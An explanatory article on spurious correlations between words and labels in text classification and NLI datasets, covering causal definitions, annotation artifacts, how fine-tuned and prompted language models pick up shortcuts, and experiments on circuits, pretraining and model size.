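# Spurious word-label correlations in text data, and whether causal explanation methods help pretrained language models

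## What a spurious correlation between a word and a label is

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative". A classifier for natural language inference (NLI) takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train such classifiers on texts that already have labels.

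Most developers start from a pretrained language model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or T5, which is a network already trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning trains the network further on labelled examples of one task so that it outputs the label. Developers can also prompt the network, which means describing the task in words without changing the network. Each layer turns the text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it to the next layer. This vector is the text's hidden representation at that layer, and it can encode a lot of information that is unnecessary for the task, such as topic or style.

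A spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the text and the label that arises for some reason other than the feature's relevance to the label, and so may not hold in new data. In statistics, the phrase covers two variables that vary together by coincidence or because something else drives both, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from the same idea. Standard training minimizes the network's average error on the labelled examples, so the network can use any word that helps predict the label, whatever the reason it helps.

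A spurious correlation between a word and a label is a property of a dataset. It becomes a shortcut only when a trained model uses the word to predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that in MNLI, a large NLI dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. That ratio alone does not show that a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on "never". When the researchers edited suspect features out of the texts and compared the predictions, they found that BERT exploited features of contradictions that RoBERTa did not, although both models had trained on the same data.

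### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 film reviews, half are about famous films and half are about obscure ones. Of the reviews of famous films, 80% are positive, compared with 40% for obscure films. Reviewers of famous films have also usually seen the advertising, so the word "trailer" appears in 60% of their reviews and 10% of the others. Within each group, reviews that mention the trailer are just as likely to be positive as reviews that don't.

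| | With "trailer" | Without "trailer" |
|---|---|---|
| Famous films | 300 reviews, 240 positive (80%) | 200 reviews, 160 positive (80%) |
| Obscure films | 50 reviews, 20 positive (40%) | 450 reviews, 180 positive (40%) |
| All films | 350 reviews, 260 positive (74%) | 650 reviews, 340 positive (52%) |

W stands for the word "trailer", F for fame and Y for a positive review. Across the whole collection, P(Y | W) is 0.74 and P(Y | not W) is 0.52, so a classifier can predict better by treating "trailer" as a sign of a positive review. But the difference is zero in both upper rows. The bottom row shows a difference because 86% of the reviews with the word are about famous films, compared with 31% of the reviews without it. Fame is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other.

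An intervention, written do(W), sets a feature to a chosen value and leaves everything else as it was. Here it would mean that somebody inserts "trailer" into reviews regardless of the film. The word would then carry no information about fame, and each group would count according to its share of the whole collection:

P(Y | do(W)) = Σ P(Y | W, F) P(F) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

where the sum runs over the values of F. Deleting the word from every review gives 0.6 as well, so the 22-point difference vanishes. The ordinary conditional probability differs only in its weights. It uses P(F | W) where the adjustment formula uses P(F), and 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 comes to 0.74.

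*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula in terms of expected values and lists its assumptions. The analyst must have measured every common cause. Each group must contain some texts with the feature and some without it. A text that already has the feature must have the same outcome it would have had if someone had put the feature there. The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet with text. An analyst can look up a film's fame, but nobody has a full list of what shapes both a reviewer's vocabulary and opinion.

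The correlation in this example can also reverse. Suppose we apply the classifier to reviews on a website where small studios send reviewers their trailers, so that the word now occurs in 10% of reviews of famous films and 60% of reviews of obscure ones. People like the same films as before, but 46% of the reviews with "trailer" are now positive, compared with 68% of those without it. A classifier that learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review therefore does worse than one that ignores the word.

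### How such correlations arise

Fame is a common cause, and so is the hospital in an example from Feder and colleagues. A research centre wants a classifier that finds a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in writing style, including the boilerplate at the top of a record. In the training set the boilerplate predicts the diagnosis, although it is useless within any one hospital. Accuracy then falls on records from a hospital outside the training set.

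The IMDb film-review dataset, a standard test for sentiment classifiers, includes some precautions against this. According to its description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, it contains at most 30 reviews per film, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. No film appears in both the training set and the test set, so a model gains little on the test by memorising a film's own vocabulary. This deals with titles and character names, but does much less about words like "trailer", which appear in reviews of many films and can stay correlated with the label in the test set.

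A correlation can also come from how examples are selected, without a common cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. For example, if there are 100 films of each genre, half of them good, the filter might keep all the comedies and only the 50 good horror films. Genre and quality are uncorrelated before the filter, but afterward every horror film in the dataset is good, so the word "ghost" predicts a positive review.

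*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of human bias in data collection, in which a person selects examples from an unbiased source where a given word is equally common under both labels. If an example contains the word and is labelled "negative", the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining texts with the word, the share of positives is 1/(2 − r), which is one half at r = 0, two thirds at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1. Collecting more data with the same procedure does not change the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

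Finally, the label can cause the word to appear. The crowd workers who wrote SNLI, an older NLI dataset, each saw an image caption and had to write one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' methods affected which words appeared under each label. Negating the caption is a quick way to contradict it, so "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many of the pictures showed dogs. The instructions may also have contributed. Their example of entailment turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

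A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not judge how it related to the premise, labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Guessing the most frequent label gives about 35%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports the same effect in a newer network, a small pretrained model that scored 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it. Some of this effect may be legitimate. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" really is a more general term than "dog", and that a model ought to learn this.

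Whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text depends on how people made the data. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) class review sentiment as a label that causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion leads to the review. The text causes the label when annotators label an existing text, for instance with its grammatical structure.

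This complicates the definition. If the opinion causes the review, then no edit to the finished review changes the opinion, and swapping "dreadful" for "superb" has as little effect on the label as inserting "trailer". One way to tell these words apart is to ask what label a reader would give the edited text. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the matter "somewhat vexed" and takes this option, treating the text as the cause. Another way is to ask whether the writer would have used a different word with a different label in mind. But by that standard "never" in SNLI is an effect of the label, even though Feder and colleagues note that negation does not go with contradiction in more naturally produced text, so a link can be causal and still not hold in other text.

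### Which correlations count as spurious

Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers by the reasons they give for calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data (44%). Others were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it causes harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Papers could give more than one reason. Most of these criteria give the same result for "trailer", but they give different results for "amazing" and "not".

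Gardner and colleagues use the broadest definition of a spurious correlation. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature alone carries information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem, so every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. A competent reader would not judge a review by "amazing" alone, because the word can also appear under a negation or in a sarcastic remark. They grant that the correlation is useful if the only goal is to sort film reviews accurately, but they are concerned with machines that are supposed to understand how language expresses sentiment.

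For a dataset builder this means driving every word towards balance. Gardner and colleagues supply a z-statistic to find words that deviate. They also advise builders to prime annotators less, and suggest pictures as prompts, since a text prompt puts particular words into people's heads. Edits to existing texts should change the label about half the time. When they looked at edited texts from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, 43% of the edits containing the typical word changed the label, and almost all words lost their detectable correlation with it. In the edited IMDb reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations looked much as they had before. This is expected, because a word that the editor leaves in place moves to the other label.

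Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend this argument and conclude that balancing cannot fully work. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs would prevent this, but the same problem returns with longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words leaves a model nothing to learn. They also think readers need some of these correlations as defaults. For example, people are usually happy to get a present, and a model should be able to assume so when the text doesn't say.

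Eisenstein objects to treating all single-word correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews, "pizza" because the reviewers like it. We can easily imagine a population that dislikes pizza, but not one that uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

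A small grammar makes the point exact by building sentences from a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the subject correlates with the sentiment, so that a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α = 0.6. Two more numbers set how often the writer states a positive or a negative opinion directly ("was delicious") and how often through a negation ("wasn't disappointing"). If writers are direct 90% of the time in both cases, "wasn't" alone is uninformative about the sentiment, but nine out of ten sentences with a favourable adjective are positive. All the words become uninformative only if α is zero and writers use a negation exactly half the time, whatever their opinion. Ordinary English violates that condition even without any bias.

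Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" flips the label even in the perfectly balanced grammar. So a word can affect the label without predicting it, and a word such as "pizza" can predict the label without affecting it. Eisenstein advises concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them should not affect it. Counting can identify the words that predict the label, but deciding whether changing them should matter requires knowledge of the task, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film.

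Veitch and colleagues formalize this requirement as counterfactual invariance. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z and all else unchanged. The requirement is that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f. In symbols, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) whichever two values z and z′ one compares, so f must give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

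Real datasets rarely contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. The condition depends on the causal direction. If the label causes the text, the predictions must not depend on Z among texts with the same true label. If the text causes the label and a common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must not depend on Z overall.

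In the film example, a classifier that got every review right would call 80% of the reviews of famous films positive and 40% of the others. Requiring the two rates to be equal would force it to make errors, but requiring equal rates only among reviews with the same true rating would not. Veitch and colleagues saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned BERT on product reviews whose label, the product category, had shaped the text. Penalising overall dependence made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes of adjective. Even meeting the right condition does not guarantee that a predictor is invariant.

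Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, think that invariance is the right aim for some words and the wrong one for others. They compare "Titanic" in a film review with "not" in an NLI pair, using two quantities from the theory of causation. Let Y(X = x) be the label a text would have if one set the feature X to x. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are then, averaged over contexts:

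PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits, in a text that has both the word and the label, would remove the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the word to a text that has neither would give it the label. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS.

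"Titanic" has a PN and a PS near zero, except in unusual cases such as a review that rates a film as equal to *Titanic*. "Not" has a low PS but a high PN. For example, if the premise describes a sum that grows over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", the pair is a contradiction, but a reader can't determine the label if "not" is blanked out. Joshi and colleagues classify most of the spurious features that researchers study in NLI as necessary but not sufficient, including lexical overlap, where most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise.

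These two kinds of feature therefore need to be handled differently. A model's prediction should not depend on "Titanic", which can be tested by swapping in another title. A model has to use "not", and goes wrong only when it uses the word without the rest of the sentence. Swapping the word doesn't test for this error, because the prediction should change. The test requires texts that share the feature but have different labels, and such texts always differ in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on pairs with high overlap but no entailment in HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built for this purpose, and 93.6% on pairs of the same description from MNLI. HANS also contains constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MNLI, so the low score is not all due to overlap. Deleting a necessary feature from the hidden representation doesn't solve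 the problem either, because it lowered accuracy considerably in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

As they admit, their definition taken strictly makes almost every word spurious, since some context can undo the effect of any word. This puts them close to Gardner and colleagues, but they add the idea of necessity. For somebody repairing a classifier, this is probably the most useful part of the dispute, because they can use it to decide whether to aim for a model that ignores a word or one that handles it better. The drawback is that PN and PS depend on the labels of edited texts, which a person has to supply or at least check, while Gardner and colleagues need only counts. The criterion from Gardner and colleagues suits someone writing a test of language understanding. It seems a poor training target for a working sentiment classifier, because it would discard "amazing".

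### Confounding in an explanation

Confounding can also mislead attempts to explain a trained model. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) divide a model at one of its layers. The lower part turns the text into a hidden representation, and the upper part turns that representation into a prediction. The features in the representation all come from the same text, so those that affect the prediction may occur together with those that do not. Zhao and colleagues compare this to ice cream sales, which predict sunburn without causing it because both rise in hot, sunny weather. A method that looks for features that predict the model's output may likewise pick out one that the model never uses. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in pretrained models.

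An explanation can name a shortcut that the classifier doesn't use, which is a different problem from confounding in the data. For example, a sentiment classifier might rely only on what reviewers write about the acting, while its hidden representation also encodes mentions of trailers. If the two topics tend to occur together in the reviews, an explanation might wrongly attribute the predictions to trailers, even though nothing is wrong with the classifier. The same explanation would be correct for a classifier that does use "trailer" as a shortcut, and that classifier would need fixing.

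Explaining a model is also different from making it robust, and Feder and colleagues treat the two separately. In an explanation, the causal system is the model itself, so a researcher can run it again with one feature changed and compare the outputs, provided that the change affects only that feature. For robustness, the causal system is the process that produced the texts and labels, which nobody can run again, so the developer needs knowledge of the task or additional data. An accurate explanation might show that "trailer" raises the predicted probability of a positive review by 20 points, but the classifier will keep making the same mistakes until somebody changes it. A developer can also make a classifier more robust by training it with the penalty of Veitch and colleagues, without explaining any of its predictions.

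## How pretrained language models take up the correlation

Fine-tuning creates shortcuts through ordinary error correction, which is easiest to see in a classifier much simpler than BERT. Suppose the classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a total s, and predicts a positive review with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average error. With the usual logistic loss, each step changes the weight of a word by

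Δw = η Σ (y − p)

where the sum runs over the reviews that contain the word, y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and η is a small constant. In the worked example above, "trailer" appeared in 260 positive and 90 negative reviews. If all weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every review and the sum is 260 × 0.5 − 90 × 0.5 = 85. The weight of "trailer" therefore rises, even though the word has no bearing on anyone's opinion.

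The weight on "trailer" stops rising when the average prediction for reviews containing the word reaches 74%, the share of them that are positive. Weights on other words, such as "superb" and "dull", can also bring the average to 74%, and once those words predict well, little error remains for "trailer" to correct. So a spurious word gains the most weight when it is easier to learn than the real evidence. Only the 90 negative reviews that contain "trailer" push its weight down, so the weight depends heavily on the number of such counterexamples.

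### What happens to the word inside the model

A pretrained model represents words as vectors rather than giving each word a single weight. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all the layers that produce these vectors, so the model can also reduce its errors by changing how it represents the spurious word. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for this change in RoBERTa. They filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. After fine-tuning, they fed single words into the model and compared the resulting vectors.

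Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted", while those of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable". After fine-tuning on online comments in which "people" appeared only in toxic ones, that word's neighbours included insults. The layer that makes the final prediction therefore receives similar representations for neutral words and words that express an opinion.

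Chew and colleagues measure this shift with a spurious score:

score = (1/K) Σ | f*(Nᵢ before) − f*(Nᵢ after) |

Here the Nᵢ are the word's K = 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, and f* is a reference classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, that rates how positive each neighbour is. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which the researchers had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases, so the change was specific to "movie".

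The filtered model labelled 95.7% of reviews correctly when the correlation held. On reviews that contained the planted words without the correlation, it scored 53.3%, close to guessing. When the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only a final layer, the scores were 89.5% and 77.3%. The gap shrank from 42 points to 12, which suggests that most of it came from the change in representation. The remaining 12 points show that a classifier can also rely on a word whose vector has not changed.

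A perfect correlation is an extreme case because the data contain no counterexamples. The 2023 preprint of the same paper reports that words also cluster wrongly under weaker correlations, though less clearly. It also gives a natural example from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, in which "spielberg" started out next to similar-looking names and ended up next to "exquisite" and "remarkable".

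### How few examples are enough

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, controlled how often the spurious feature appeared. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts from the IMDb reviews. A program replaced the actors' names with slots, where the researchers could insert another actor of the same gender. For each model they arbitrarily chose a "Good" actor, whose name they put into positive training reviews, and a "Bad" actor, whose name they put into negative ones.

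They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 24,862 of these extracts. In the main experiment each name appeared in about 72 of them, or 0.3%. (The paper gives this setting once as "0.03%", but 72 out of 24,862 is 0.3%.) The test used about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions: with the original actor, the Good actor and the Bad actor. Averaged over four models, each with its own pair of actors, the accuracies were:

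| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The researchers measure the harm as the average loss of accuracy when the name points to the wrong label, which here is ½[(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)], or 33 points. A name that appeared in one out of 300 training reviews was enough to make GPT-2 misjudge two thirds of the negative reviews that contained it.

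At a frequency of 1%, about 250 reviews per name, the models got almost every review with a misleading name wrong. At 0.1%, about 24 reviews per name, the effect was still clear on average but varied a lot between actors. On negative reviews with the Good actor's name, two of the four models lost about 15 points and the other two lost less than one. GPT-2 seems to learn the shortcut only some of the time at around this frequency. Each pair of actors had only one model at each frequency, so the difference may be due to the names themselves or to chance.

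With frequency fixed at 0.1%, Eshuijs and colleagues also varied purity, their term for the share of a name's training reviews that carry the expected label. At 80% purity, about five of a name's 24 reviews contradicted the correlation, yet the misleading name still lowered performance by about 4 points. Standard training doesn't discount an unreliable feature as long as it helps on average. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method that discounts such features by favouring relationships that stay stable across different parts of the data.

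### The circuit that carries the shortcut

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that use the name to predict a label. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these components that is enough to perform a given task.

Their method, path patching, is a form of intervention on the model itself, and it takes three runs:

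1. The model processes a review that contains the Bad actor's name.
2. The model processes the same review with a random name of the same gender and length, and the researchers store the output of every component.
3. The model processes the original review again, but the researchers replace one component's output with the stored one.

If the prediction changes in the third run, that component helped carry the effect of the name. The researchers measure the change in the difference between the model's scores for the two labels. They can also choose which later components receive the replaced output, which lets them separate the component's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other parts of the network.

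Using 200 positive reviews, the researchers found that a few attention heads in late layers, which they call label heads, had the largest direct effect. Head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11) had the strongest effect, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. Head 11.2 attended more to the actor's name than to a random name, and its output shifted the scores further. No MLP layer had a notable direct effect. In a second round, the researchers replaced outputs only where they fed into the label heads. This time the MLP layers had the largest effect, particularly the first one.

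These results suggest that the early MLP layers add information to the vector at the name's position, and that the label heads then copy this information to the end of the prompt, where GPT-2 makes its prediction. Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, the copied information can reflect only the name and what comes before it. This is why Eshuijs and colleagues say the model decides on a label before it has processed the whole text.

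To check the circuit, they gave the model reviews with a random name and inserted only the circuit's outputs from the run with the Bad actor. In positive reviews, the Bad actor's real name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the circuit alone lowered it by 11, or 57% of the effect. In negative reviews, where the name points to the right label, the circuit reproduced 69% of the gain. The rest of the effect must come from other parts of the model. Switching off the heads that contributed most to the label reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and barely changed accuracy on reviews with the original actors.

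The circuit relied mostly on a few components when the planted names were frequent. With rarer names, more components took part, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished the planted name from a random one. The mechanism is therefore easiest to identify in models with the strongest shortcuts, and a search for a few responsible heads may miss a weak shortcut. The experiments cover only actors' names in one small model, and other kinds of shortcut may work differently.

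### What pretraining adds

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) gave the first systematic answer in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS, the test of lexical overlap mentioned above. BERT trained from random weights scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and the large version of RoBERTa, pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

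Tu and colleagues traced this advantage to counterexamples in the training data. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. To test the importance of counterexamples, the researchers removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those with the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training set, most pretrained models performed close to chance on HANS, as poorly as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

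The advantage of pretraining also depended on how hard the counterexamples were to learn from. Tu and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of questions, where a model has to decide whether both mean the same thing. The training data contained 247 pairs with identical words but different meanings. Pretraining gave no consistent benefit on PAWS, a test made of such pairs. BERT scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it. Models trained directly on examples from each test quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

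Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept improving until about the tenth. Ending training when ordinary test accuracy levels off may therefore leave the model still relying heavily on the shortcut.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer a theoretical reason for the limits of pretraining. They analyse logistic regression on inputs that vary in some directions and not in others. Training from initial weights w₀ then ends at

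ŵ = w* + w₀⊥

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and w₀⊥ is the part of the initial weights that lies in the directions where those data don't vary. Pretraining can change w₀ and thus how the model handles inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. It cannot change the weight of "trailer", because "trailer" is present in some of the training reviews and absent from others. The theorem assumes fixed input features and training that runs to the minimum, and fine-tuning a language model usually meets neither condition.

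Their experiments with images fit the theory. When a colour tint predicted the label in training but not in the test, pretrained models did no better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. Pretraining helped considerably when the test images were upside down or had a tint that was absent from training. The results on HANS are compatible with this, because pretraining also raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs from 67.9% to 84.5%, and Tu and colleagues attribute the gain on HANS to better learning of a rare group. Pretraining helps a model learn more from the counterexamples in its training data, but it doesn't otherwise help it identify spurious correlations.

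### Whether larger models resist shortcuts

BERT and GPT-2 are very small by current standards, so Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, compared BERT with three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They planted three kinds of shortcut in Yelp restaurant reviews, short comments labelled by emotion, and beer reviews, and fine-tuned all four models on these texts. An occurrence shortcut is a word or a type of word, such as "honestly" or the name of a country. A style shortcut is a way of writing, such as formal language or an imitation of Hemingway. A concept shortcut is a topic, such as a beer's aroma when the task is to rate how it feels in the mouth.

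The researchers set the strength of each shortcut with a number λ between 0 and 1. On Yelp, for example, they added "honestly" to five-star reviews with probability λ, to four-star reviews with probability 0.75λ, and so on down to zero for one-star reviews. One test set had the same pattern at full strength, and another had it reversed. The table gives the drop in macro F1, in points, between the two test sets for λ = 1. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts every label equally.

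| Shortcut | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp: country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Yelp: formal or casual style | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Emotions: "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions: author's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Beer: aroma mentioned | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Beer: opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

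Across the twelve combinations of dataset and shortcut, the average drop was 33 points for BERT, 11 for Llama2-7B, 16 for Llama2-13B and 15 for Llama3-8B. The Llama models were clearly more robust than BERT, but the most robust of them was neither the largest nor the newest. The ranking of the three is uncertain because the 56-point drop for Llama2-13B was not statistically significant, and without it that model's average falls to 13. For most models and shortcuts, the drop shrank as λ fell.

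On Yelp, Llama3-8B handled most of the occurrence shortcuts well but lost 25 points on a style shortcut, in which formality predicted the rating. Llama2-7B lost far less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining helps a model pick up subtle features, which can then become shortcuts. A model has to distinguish formal from casual language before it can use the difference to predict a rating.

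Later experiments also suggest that model size has a modest effect at best. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, using the same grammatical pattern for all facts of one kind, such as which country a place is in. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when the prompt used the familiar pattern, and 40% to 51% when it used the pattern of another kind of fact. When the researchers replaced words in the familiar pattern with their opposites, the models still gave the answer to the original prompt about 90% of the time. Neither size nor earlier training to follow instructions removed this dependence on grammar.

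Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but on arithmetic problems it mostly held steady or rose slightly. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but the researchers call that result inconclusive.

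### Correlations that come from pretraining

Some researchers believe that pretraining introduces spurious correlations in addition to those in the fine-tuning data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) assumes this in its causal model, which includes an unobserved confounder that a language model inherits from pretraining. Chew and colleagues instead assume that a pretrained model is unlikely to contain the shortcut before fine-tuning, because it has never seen the task's labels. They acknowledge that their work doesn't cover bias in the pretraining text.

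Prompted models offer a way to test this, since a spurious correlation that affects their answers can't come from fine-tuning on the task. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether patients used drugs, based on the social history in their medical notes. Among patients with no recorded drug use, the model wrongly reported it for 66% of those who drank alcohol and 29% of the others. The figures for smoking were similar. Deleting mentions of alcohol lowered the rate for drinkers only to 55%, so most of the gap has another source, perhaps other differences between the notes.

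Three worked examples in the prompt lowered the error rates to 48% and 12%, but the gap between the two groups stayed at 37 points. Asking the model to reason step by step brought the rates down to 34% and 7%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on similar notes cut its rates from 73% and 37% to 32% and 12%. In this case fine-tuning weakened a spurious correlation, presumably because the notes included many patients who drank but didn't use drugs. The researchers think the association probably comes from pretraining, but they did not examine the pretraining text.

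In a cleaner test, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to diagnose 16 diseases for which the patient's gender has no diagnostic value. They gave it each set of notes twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender. The diagnosis changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. This shows that the model uses the word even without fine-tuning on the task.

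*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports controlled experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Stronger spurious correlations made the models worse both at recalling facts about people they had learned about and at declining to answer questions about people they had not. This happened whether the models learned the correlations during pretraining or later, with newly added facts, and the larger models did no better. So small models, at least, can learn spurious correlations during pretraining.

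In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight recent large models on NLI using prompts alone. They removed all the nouns from MNLI, which makes many pairs impossible for people to judge, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. The seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of it. On ANLI, which has fewer cues because its writers had to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. Size made little difference. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), but this result comes from one model and 400 items per dataset.

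The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, the researchers had two other language models write new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without the cues. Large models can therefore use the annotation cues in NLI without being fine-tuned on it.

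That does not show that they depend on these cues in normal use. On intact pairs without the cues, the same models were right 93% to 98% of the time. Deleting the nouns removes most of the other evidence, so a model has to answer from what remains. Swapping the gender word is a stricter test because it leaves all the medical evidence in place.

### When pretraining protects and when it adds

The two views are mostly about different correlations. Planting an actor's name in film reviews creates a correlation in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining helps against such a correlation if the data also contain counterexamples, the counterexamples follow a pattern the model can learn from a few hundred cases, and training goes on long enough. It helps little when the correlation is nearly perfect, and a small, balanced dataset can then work better than a large, biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues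 found that a pretrained model for classifying hair colour was more robust after fine-tuning on 64 balanced photographs than on the full biased dataset.

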